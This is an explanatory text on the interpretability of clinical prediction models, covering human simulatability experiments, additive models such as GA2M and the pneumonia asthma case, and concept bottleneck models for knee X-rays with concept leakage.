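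Clinicians often ask counterfactual questions, such as how a patient's seizure risk would change if a witness explained that the patient's arm was only shivering. With 2HELPS2B, the clinician subtracts 1 point, and the recommended monitoring time falls from 24 hours to 12. Nothing else needs recalculating, because each item adds the same amount whatever the others are.

The three-unit neural network from the previous section is much less convenient. It gave a 70-year-old with a fast respiratory rate and high-flow oxygen a 13% risk of returning to intensive care. If the patient then becomes confused, the first unit goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the second from 0.6 to 1.3, and the third from 0 to 0.5. The total z rises from −1.9 to −0.9, and the risk rises to 29%. Changing one input means recalculating all three units, and the earlier answer is of little help.

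Researchers would like to predict, without recruiting people each time, how hard a model is to simulate. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. Each question on a path through a decision tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. The endpoint takes two more. In the same tree, a patient who passes through five questions requires 17 operations, and one who passes through ten requires 32. The count therefore measures Lipton's second subtype of simulatability, the number of steps per prediction.

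Operations differ in difficulty, however. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, put multiple-choice questions about 1,000 random formulas to 334 people, mostly recruited through universities and social media. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph, and the other half asked about its behaviour, for example whether it was always defined. From the answers they fitted a score for how well people cope with a formula, based on the share of correct answers and the confidence behind them:

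score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (size) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another)

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. Adding one more number to a sum lowers the score by 0.9, because it adds one operation and increases the size by two. Taking a square root lowers the score by 4.1, and taking the square root of a sine lowers it by 8.6 more than taking the sine alone. The fit is loose, with an average error of 26 percentage points, and it mixes questions about simulatability and decomposability. Still, it supports the design of point scores, which keep the additions and replace the exponential with a table.

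### How well people compute models

Slack and colleagues tested their idea on 1,000 people recruited online, each with at least a high school education. Every participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The inputs were meaningless letters with values such as −218, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. For the regression and the network, a worksheet set out each multiplication and sum with a blank for the result. After giving the model's yes-or-no answer, participants saw the same input with one value changed and had to give the new answer. They could see the earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in for the new ones. Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

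| Model | Correct output | Correct after a change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would have produced 50% in the first two columns, so those figures overstate how many people could do the calculation. If everyone who could not do it guessed, about 54% worked out the tree's answer, 27% the regression's and 20% the network's. On the changed input, the result for the network was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

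The regression did not clearly beat the network at plain simulation, which supports Lipton's doubts about linear models, although the ones tested had at most five inputs. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 and four other values by weights such as −0.26 is a very different task from counting to 2. The regression's advantage appeared when an input changed, as the shivering patient would suggest, because the change alters one line of the worksheet.

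People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy fell as operations increased for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two models. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which led Slack and colleagues to suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. That limit is tentative because only neural networks required so many operations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of operation count from that of model type.

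*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity make explanations hard for people to use. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of rules of the form "if these symptoms, then these classes of drug". Participants had to choose a treatment that fitted the rules, check whether a proposed treatment fitted them, or say whether changing one symptom would change the result of that check. The patients were aliens, so participants could not rely on medical knowledge, and a parallel version used the aliens' food preferences instead. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed only about 370, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions.

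These participants took longer to answer when the rules were more complex. In the medical version, each additional line added about 1 second to an answer and each newly defined concept about 6. Naming the concept and defining it on a separate line slowed people by a further 13 seconds compared with spelling it out wherever it applied. Questions about a changed symptom took 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain simulation, and people got more of them wrong. But longer rules and extra concepts had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

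Complexity may cause errors even when people are patient. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had already removed those who could not do the task. Slack and colleagues screened participants much less strictly and found many more errors. A nurse with several patients waiting may not have the extra 20 seconds, and would then make more mistakes because of the complexity.

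The result on named concepts is harder to apply to medicine. For example, 2HELPS2B uses the named concept "plus features" and defines it in a footnote. A layperson would have to look up the definition each time, but an experienced EEG reader recognises the concept as a single thing.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

The usual hope is that people will rely appropriately on models they can simulate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

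The model was a linear regression. In its small version, it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants one of two versions of a model that predicts apartment prices. The smaller version used the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and it predicted a price of $878,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet. The larger version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each version, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, which made four groups. With one exception, the apartments were chosen so that both versions gave the same price after rounding. For the apartments with matching prices, all four groups saw the same predicted price and differed only in how much of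 the model they saw.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments with their real prices and then evaluated twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights.

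Better simulation did not lead people to use the model more. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the small visible model deviated from its predictions as much as those with the large hidden one. Staying closer would have improved their estimates, since in every group the model's predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' final estimates. Participants who saw the small visible model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no effect on their estimates, and the difference did not recur in the second experiment.

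The last apartment tested whether participants would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment at about $1.5 million. Participants who saw the weights had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not see them. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the United States, gave the same result. Results were mixed for a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

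In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate every price before they heard about the model, and then revise their estimates. They then calculated each person's weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the model's prediction divided by how far away they started. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice was about the same for the small visible model and the large hidden one. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at resisting the inflated price.

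Two explanations fit this pattern. A display full of numbers may distract people from the apartment. People who simulate the model correctly have also just arrived at a figure of $1.5 million, which may pull their own estimate upwards. Those without the weights tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction and started from a better number. In the third experiment, everyone had looked at the apartment and committed to an estimate before seeing any weights.

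The fourth experiment separated the two explanations by dropping the step in which people simulated the model. Half of the 800 participants also saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on their own simulation cannot fully explain the effect. With the message, both groups moved further from those prices, and the difference between them nearly disappeared. This makes distraction the more likely cause and suggests a simple remedy. For instance, when a 2HELPS2B score is about to appear for a patient monitored after cardiac arrest, the display could warn that the validation excluded such patients.

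Visible weights can still help people find a model's weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the weights, noticed how much the model added to the price for a third bathroom, and used this to design a test case it would get wrong. They had time to look for weaknesses, as a hospital committee might before adopting a model, whereas their participants were trying to price an apartment.

### From lay participants to clinicians

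Clinicians' expertise could make them better or worse at simulating a model than the participants in the apartment and alien medicine experiments. A neurologist knows far more about seizures than the participants knew about property, and might notice an odd case without a red message. But an expert may also predict the sensible answer instead of the model's answer, much as participants who weren't shown the weights assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. For example, 2HELPS2B has no item for coma, but a physician who estimates the score from memory may still raise the risk for a comatose patient.

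Difficulty with arithmetic also affects hospital work, as early warning scores show. Nurses calculate these scores by giving each vital sign points according to how far it is from normal, then adding the points. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a 2019 review, describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses arrived at the correct score, and a hospital study that found wrong totals for 18.9% of patients. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (2015) cites error rates above 20% from earlier work and notes that they depend on the complexity of the score. It also cites a study in which staff made more errors on the ward than in the classroom, even with a handheld computer. A laboratory test is therefore likely to overestimate how well people can compute a model by hand in practice.

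Filling in a score can be useful even when the total is wrong, because it may make people look at the patient, roughly as the red message made people look at the apartments. In the simulation where so few nurses scored correctly, 53% of the trained nurses measured the patient's respiratory rate, compared with 25% of the untrained ones.

Some hospitals now use software to calculate scores. *AutoPEWS* (2020) describes a hospital where nurses calculated a children's early warning score by hand, and audits showed that the totals often did not match the vital signs in the chart. Automating the calculation made it more accurate. Once software does the adding, simulatability matters mainly for checking. A nurse who sees a total of 6 beside normal vital signs can tell that something has gone wrong and find the item that caused it. Checking takes far less arithmetic than calculating every score by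 hand, and people need to do it only when a result looks strange.

Developers still design for hand calculation. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a way to derive point scores from boosted decision rules that are easy to evaluate by hand. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 practising clinicians compared scores written with the help of language models with scores from an established method. They said which would be easier to apply at the bedside under time pressure, and whether they would accept a score that required mental arithmetic, such as multiplying by 3 or 5. Their opinions about ease matter for adoption but may be a poor guide to the error rate on a ward, as the early warning scores show.

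Recent research on clinicians' understanding of models also relies heavily on self-reports. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), clinicians reported that explanations improved their understanding of a model, especially explanations that showed how much each input contributed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found 33 studies that had explicitly measured whether clinicians could understand an explanation, and 25 of them reported a benefit. Most used ratings, questionnaires or structured tasks. One study in the review compared how well clinicians understood with how well they thought they understood, and the two often differed. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for asking a clinician to predict the model's output for ten patients and counting the correct answers.

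Such tests are slow and need many busy people, so some researchers use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can bypass the explanation and still predict the output, in which case its success is no evidence that the explanation helped. The substitution makes even less sense for a point score, because a language model's ability to add six small numbers correctly is no evidence that a tired resident can do so on a night shift.

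## Decomposability in patient records: additive models

Point scores such as 2HELPS2B stay small by treating each finding as present or absent. This suits a seizure history but not a measurement such as body temperature, where the risk of death may be low over a wide middle range and high at both ends. An additive model gives each input a curve instead of a point value. A model with 50 curves is too big to work through by hand, but a clinician can still look at one curve at a time. This is why additive models are the usual example of decomposability for tabular patient data.

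### Reading a prediction off the curves

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the generalised additive model in the 1980s. For a yes-or-no outcome, it replaces the weights of logistic regression with functions:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The same logistic formula as before converts z, the log-odds, into a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a value above zero means the input raises this patient's risk compared with the baseline b₀.

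Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used an extension named GA2M, which adds terms for selected pairs of inputs:

z = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A term for a pair of inputs is a surface, which developers can plot as a heat map. Terms for three or more inputs would be much harder to draw.

An invented model of death from pneumonia shows the arithmetic. Its baseline log-odds are −2.2, a risk of 10%, and it has three curves, each simplified here to three steps. Blood urea nitrogen is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

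| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 70: −0.2 | 70 to 84: +0.2 | 85 or over: +0.4 |
| Breaths per minute | under 28: −0.1 | 28 to 39: +0.3 | 40 or more: +0.8 |
| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | under 30: −0.2 | 30 to 49: +0.3 | 50 or more: +0.6 |

A 78-year-old who breathes 32 times a minute and has a urea level of 55 gets z = −2.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = −1.1, which is a risk of 25%. If the breathing slows to 22, only one contribution changes, from +0.3 to −0.1, and the risk falls to 18%. A pair term for age and urea would add one more look-up, and the age curve alone would no longer show the full effect of age. If that term were −0.1 for this patient, the original risk would be 23% instead of 25%.

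### How boosting draws a curve

Older additive models used splines, smooth curves made of joined pieces. Caruana and colleagues found that splines caught the broad trends in their data but missed detail, and preferred boosted trees. The best-known software for building additive models from boosted trees is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues presented in *InterpretML* (2019) as a fast implementation of GA2M.

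Training starts with every curve flat at zero, so every patient gets the baseline risk. If that is 11%, the model's error is 0.89 for a patient who died and −0.11 for one who survived. The procedure takes a single input, say age, and looks for the cut that best separates the positive errors from the negative ones. Suppose the best cut is at 70, with 16% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones having died. The average errors in the two groups are +0.05 and −0.06. Dividing them by 0.11 × 0.89 converts them to log-odds corrections of about +0.5 and −0.6. The procedure applies only a small fraction of each correction, for example 4%, so the age curve rises by 0.02 above 70 and drops by 0.02 below.

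The algorithm then recalculates the error for every patient and moves on to the next input. After the last input it returns to age, where the most useful cut may now be at 85. Over thousands of rounds, the small adjustments for each input add up to a step function, which the software stores as a look-up table. Training stops when predictions for held-back records no longer improve. Because each adjustment uses only one input, the adjustments for age add up to everything the model does with age. An ordinary boosted tree can split on age and then on breathing, so its adjustments can't be separated by input afterwards.

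The software repeats all this on different random samples of the records, averages the curves, and uses the spread between versions to calculate each curve's error bars. It adds pair terms last. Caruana (2020) describes holding the finished curves fixed, ranking all possible pairs by how well they match the remaining errors, and boosting only the best few. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, of which the pneumonia model described below uses ten.

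Nori and colleagues reasoned that strict rotation and tiny steps make the order of the inputs irrelevant and reduce problems from correlated inputs. The current software no longer rotates strictly. According to InterpretML's documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default since February 2024 has included ten "greedy" steps for every step in rotation. Each greedy step updates the input expected to improve the model most. The developers warn that this may raise accuracy but can change the curves. A hospital that updates the software and retrains on the same records may therefore have to interpret its model again.

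### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of pneumonia care by finding patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained models on 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the methods was a program that learns if-then rules. An example rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) classes a patient as low risk if they are younger than 23 and have a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. A second program chose which rules to keep, and it could treat classing a patient who died as low risk as up to 80 times worse than classing a survivor as high risk. One version classed 35% of the test patients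 as low risk, and 1% of those had died. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that everyone in the data had been in hospital, so anyone who used the model to send people home was assuming that low-risk patients would do equally well there.

That assumption failed for patients with asthma. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma as an input but do not print the rule. The project's physicians thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that doctors consider them high-risk and admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This care lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Using the model to send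 them home would have taken away the care that made their risk look low. The explanation is convincing, but it came from a meeting, and neither of Caruana's accounts tests it against treatment records.

Caruana had trained a neural network on the same data, but the team decided against using it on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that no rule had exposed. It might have learned, for example, that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they only had to change one weight to correct this.

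Choosing logistic regression over the network out of caution lost them little accuracy on these data. Caruana and colleagues report that the network's AUROC was only about 0.02 higher. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods by the share of predicted survivors who had died, and all eight were within one percentage point of each other. The loss would have been larger on the project's other pneumonia data set, where the AUROC was 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression.

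### The same pattern twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients and fitted a GA2M with 46 curves and ten pair terms. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pair terms, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen for each measurement, such as ages 64 to 68. With the same ranges, the GA2M's AUROC fell by about 0.01, so fitting curves to the data accounted for much of its lead over the regression.

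Many of those curves agree with medical knowledge. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7. The asthma term is again negative. The model also assigns lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these patterns too.

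They can repair such a term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. If the invented 78-year-old also had asthma and the term gave −0.4, the risk would be 18%. Setting the term to zero returns the risk to 25%, and changing the term to +0.4 raises the risk to 33%. The records cannot show which correction is right, because they contain few if any asthma patients whom doctors treated casually. In a 2024 interview with the *North Carolina Medical Journal*, Caruana makes the same point about a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease. No model can learn from that hospital's records what would happen without the aspirin.

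The repaired model will score worse than the original on held-out records, because they contain the same pattern. Caruana argues that the original is not wrong in itself. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should keep the negative term, but a doctor deciding whom to admit should not. The repair therefore depends on a clinical judgement about how the model will be used, and someone has to record that judgement because the lower scores will seem to contradict it.

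### Inputs that share an effect

The pneumonia case shows that people can find a dangerous term by reading it, but they may not understand every term they can read. A curve shows how the log-odds change with one input while the model's other inputs stay fixed, which can be very unrealistic when inputs are correlated.

Urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose that in the training data they are always high together or low together, and that patients with high values have log-odds 0.8 above the baseline of −2.2. At least four pairs of curves fit such data equally well. (Low values contribute zero, to keep the sums simple.)

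| High urea adds | High creatinine adds | Risk if both are high | Risk if only urea is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | 20% | 14% |
| 0 | +0.8 | 20% | 10% |
| +1.2 | −0.4 | 20% | 27% |

Testing on similar patients could not distinguish these models, yet a clinician would draw four different conclusions from them, including that creatinine is irrelevant and that high creatinine is protective. Their predictions would differ for a patient with bleeding in the gut, which can raise urea without raising creatinine.

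Boosting in strict rotation would come close to the second row, because it fits each input in turn to a small share of the remaining error. This split looks the fairest, but it makes one strong warning sign look like two weak ones. It also makes the model harder to repair, because if a committee objected to the creatinine term and set it to zero, half of the effect would remain under urea. Greedy steps could instead assign most of the effect to whichever of two similar inputs predicts slightly better.

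Caruana and colleagues' second model has this problem on a large scale. It predicts readmission within 30 days from 3,956 inputs, and they trained it on 195,901 patients. For one patient with a 93% risk, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient visits ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six and in the last three. These contributions of 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 together triple the odds. But a new admission raises all four counts at once, so no single curve shows what one more admission does to the risk.

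### Signs that flip

Lipton's flu example showed that adding age to a regression can change the sign of the weight on vaccination. A weight could also change sign in a model of the pneumonia data, though the reason is less obvious. Cooper and colleagues list ten diseases among the inputs, including asthma, and an eleventh input that counts how many of the ten the patient has.

Suppose asthma raises the log-odds of death by 0.1 and each of the other nine diseases raises them by 0.4. A model without a disease count would have these values as its terms. A model with the count could add 0.3 for every disease, another 0.1 for each of the nine, and −0.2 for asthma. A patient with only asthma would still get 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and all other predictions would also stay the same. The asthma term is now negative because it is relative to other diseases, but a reader would naturally take it as relative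 to good health.

The asthma finding still stands, since the rule learner had reached it separately and the physicians recognised it. But chronic lung disease, which is also one of the ten, now has a second possible explanation. Its term could be negative because such patients receive better care, or partly because lung disease is less deadly than cancer or heart failure once the model has accounted for the count. Checking this would require removing the count, retraining the model and examining the term again. Caruana and colleagues caution that adding or removing inputs would change the remaining curves, and that their models reflect only correlation.

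### Pair terms that hide single effects

Pair terms create another ambiguity, because a surface over two inputs can express anything that two separate curves can. The invented pair term below combines age and cancer, with equal numbers of patients in all four cells.

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 70 or over | −0.1 | +0.3 |

If the model's separate curves for age and cancer were flat, a reader who looked only at them would conclude that neither matters. But the values in the table average −0.3 without cancer and +0.3 with it, and −0.1 for younger patients and +0.1 for older ones. A procedure called purification moves these averages into the separate curves without changing the model's predictions. The pair term then contains only the true interaction, which here is +0.1 or −0.1 in each cell.

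Caruana describes freezing the single-variable curves before fitting the pairwise terms, which makes the problem less likely to arise. InterpretML also lets developers boost both kinds of term at once, which removes that protection.

Purified curves are easier to read, but they depend on which patients are in the data. If only 10% of patients in each age group had cancer, the averages for the two age groups would be −0.42 and −0.06. The gap between younger and older patients on the age curve would widen from 0.2 to 0.36, although each patient's prediction would stay the same. Two hospitals could therefore purify the same model on their own patients and publish different age curves.

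The pneumonia model built by Caruana and colleagues has a pair term for age and cancer. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, as expected, but in patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest adults and falls with age. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers. A doctor who read only the age curve would wrongly conclude that risk rises with age for patients with cancer too.

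### Curves drawn from gaps in the record

The heart rate curve in the pneumonia model puzzled Caruana and colleagues. Predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates but constant between 40 and 120 beats a minute. They then found that the data contained no heart rates in that range and that the recorded value was zero for 91% of patients. Cooper and colleagues explain that the company that compiled the database had entered zero both when a result was normal and when it was missing from the patient's file.

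So no patient's data helped to determine the middle of the curve. If a hospital connected the model to its own records, where a normal pulse appears as 75, the software would look up a value from that part of the curve without giving an error message.

Urea is coded the same way. Caruana and colleagues noticed that a value of zero lowers the risk, and took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who appear healthy. They may be right, but zero also covers every patient whose urea was tested and normal, and normal kidney function would lower the risk on its own. The curve is easy to read, but it is consistent with both explanations. By default, InterpretML gives missing values their own entry in the look-up table, which helps only if the database recorded them separately from normal ones.

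Inputs can be obscure even when they have names. For a patient with an average risk of readmission, one of the leading terms was "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", with a value of 3. Caruana and colleagues describe it as a benign abdominal tumour, which contradicts the name, and readers cannot tell from the name what there were three of. Other inputs in that model summarise doctors' notes. Obscure inputs make the model less decomposable, even if their curves are clear. The problem is worse for inputs that a neural network extracts from an image.

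### Constraints and edits

Some curves have clinically implausible kinks. In the pneumonia model, risk seems to fall after the age of 100, probably because there were so few patients that old. A monotonicity constraint removes such kinks by requiring a curve to move in one direction only. Developers can impose it during training, or afterwards by averaging neighbouring steps that are in the wrong order. If 900 patients in one age band score +0.35 and 100 in the next score +0.05, all 1,000 get +0.32.

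InterpretML's developers generally recommend applying the constraint after training, because boosting under a constraint may compensate through a correlated input and so hide the violation. For example, if developers forbade a negative asthma term during training, the reduction in risk could move to wheezing, which many of the same patients have. The asthma curve would look correct, but the model's predictions would still support sending those patients home. Deleting asthma from the data before training can have the same result. Caruana therefore advises keeping a troublesome variable in the data, so that its effect is concentrated in one visible term, and editing that term after training.

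InterpretML's function for straightening a curve after training adjusts only that curve and not the pair terms, so risk could still fall with age among cancer patients. Developers who need a guarantee must exclude every pair term that involves age, and the model could then no longer show how the effect of age differs between patients with and without cancer. A constraint can also erase a real pattern. In the readmission model, babies under two months have a lower risk than those aged three to 15 months, probably because hospitals do not discharge newborns who are unwell. Requiring risk to only rise or only fall with age would flatten this pattern.

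Editing needs very little technical skill. InterpretML has commands that remove a term or multiply it by a chosen factor, and GAM Changer, a visual editor, lets a clinician reshape a curve. This ease is also a hazard, because a physician can use the same tool that corrects the asthma term to introduce a prejudice or a misreading of a shared effect. Edits disappear when the hospital retrains the model, unless someone repeats them. It would be sensible to require a written reason for each edit and to check which correlated inputs and pair terms might still have the old effect.

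Most of this work falls to the people who prepare a model, since its users have little interest in it. Caruana said in the 2024 interview that many end users never want to look at the model and would rather have a red, yellow or green light. They might click for details only when the light strongly conflicts with a decision they are about to make. He also said that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen patterns that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose. Bedside clinicians who see only a green light depend on someone else to have found these patterns. Caruana's estimate is one developer's impression, and he helped create the method he recommends, but the pneumonia model alone had three possible examples.

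## Decomposability in images and signals: named concepts and prototypes

The curves in an additive model are readable because clinicians know what age and urea are. A knee X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 inputs, each the brightness of one spot, and none has a clinical meaning alone. The same pixel may show bone in one patient and the gap between bones in another, and moving the leg slightly changes most of the values without changing the diagnosis. Waveforms have the same problem. A single EEG sample is a voltage at one electrode at one instant, and a spike exists only as a pattern across many samples.

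A heatmap can show which pixels influenced a prediction, but not what those pixels represent. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the edge of a lung nodule. The model might have responded to spikes, lobes, an irregular margin or the texture, and the heatmap would look the same in each case.

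The 2HELPS2B score avoids the problem by having a human reader check the EEG waveform for five named findings before the points are added up. The sixth item, a past seizure, comes from the patient's history. Two kinds of neural network automate the reader's task. A concept bottleneck model outputs named findings and bases its diagnosis on them, while a prototype network compares parts of the image with stored examples from earlier patients.

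### From image to findings to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned an old idea into a general recipe for neural networks. One network, g, takes the image x and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list. A second model, f, takes only those scores and returns the diagnosis:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

An invented model for knee osteoarthritis shows how this works. It scores three findings from 0 to 3, and its last step is a weighted sum that gives a severity grade from 0 to 3:

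grade = 0.1 + 0.6 × (joint-space narrowing) + 0.3 × (bone spurs) + 0.2 × (hardened bone)

For one X-ray, g returns 2.1 for narrowing, 0.2 for spurs and 1.0 for hardened bone, so the grade is 1.62. A radiologist who sees an obvious spur can replace the 0.2 with a 2, and the grade rises to 2.16. Koh and colleagues call this replacement an intervention. It changes the model's score for a finding, and the new grade is not a prediction of what would happen if a surgeon removed the spur.

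Training requires images for which experts have recorded both the findings c and the diagnosis y. The loss, which training tries to minimise, has a part for each:

loss = (ŷ − y)² + λ × Σ (ĉⱼ − cⱼ)²

Suppose the true grade of this knee is 2 and the true findings are 2, 2 and 1. The error in the grade contributes 0.14 and the errors in the findings add up to 3.25, nearly all of it from the missed spur. If λ is 1, the loss is 3.39, and training will mainly reduce the error in the spur. If λ is 0.01, the findings contribute only 0.03, and training will mainly reduce the error in the grade.

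Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g and f. Joint training fits both at once with the loss above. Sequential training first fits g to the experts' findings, then trains f on the scores that g produces. Independent training fits g the same way but trains f on the experts' findings, so f receives g's scores only when the model is used.

### The knee experiment

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-ray observations of 4,172 people with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. They predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they reduced to four levels. The ten findings were joint-space narrowing, spurs on the thigh bone, spurs on the shin bone, and hardening of each bone, each scored separately for the inner and outer side of the knee.

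The typical error (root mean square error) was 0.42 of a grade with joint or sequential training, and 0.44 both with independent training and for an ordinary network that predicted the grade directly from the image. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it.

Correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a clinician, made the corrections by replacing the model's scores with the values recorded in the data set. It started with the findings whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues say that only studies with people could show whether a radiologist and the model together do better than either alone.

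The task also favours the method, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, and few diagnoses follow so closely from a short list of visible findings. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that a model given the true values of all ten findings had an error of only 0.16.

In one version of the model, trained jointly with λ at 0.01, the scores matched the true findings less well, and correcting them to the true values slightly increased the error.

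### Scores that carry more than their name

A concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose two knees both have grade 1 spurs, but one has mild arthritis and the other severe. Joint training can produce spur scores of 1.0 for the mild case and 1.3 for the severe one. Both round to 1, so the spur score looks accurate, but f learns to predict severity from the decimal. Researchers call this concept leakage. If a radiologist corrects 1.3 to 1, the information about severity is lost and the prediction may get worse.

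Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage on the same knee data. For each of the ten findings, they trained a model with only that finding in the bottleneck and compared it with a model that received the finding's true value.

| Where the findings come from | Error with one finding (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
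| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one finding did almost as well as one with all ten, and far better than the true value of that finding allows. Its single score, labelled as a spur, for example, must have encoded much of the information about the grade. This happened even with λ at 1, the setting for which Koh and colleagues reported good results. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only safe choice, since f then learns from recorded findings, which contain no such hidden information.

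*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses this comparison to measure leakage, defined as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. The measure can miss leakage in a model that is inaccurate for other reasons. For example, if the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and a model with poor concept scores reaches 78% partly by leakage, the measured leakage is zero.

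Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no scores would reduce leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that they leak more than continuous scores. The knee example suggests they leak less, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 has no decimals to read. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also suggests this. In its tests on everyday photographs, a model that learned its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, which the paper attributes to the continuous scores. A new design that represents how concepts depend on one another showed no leakage.

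### Findings missing from the list

Koh and colleagues began with 18 findings and dropped eight, including bone cysts and calcified cartilage, so a radiologist who notices a cyst cannot enter it into the model. Each of the eight was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, which left too few examples to learn from, and including them made the grades less accurate.

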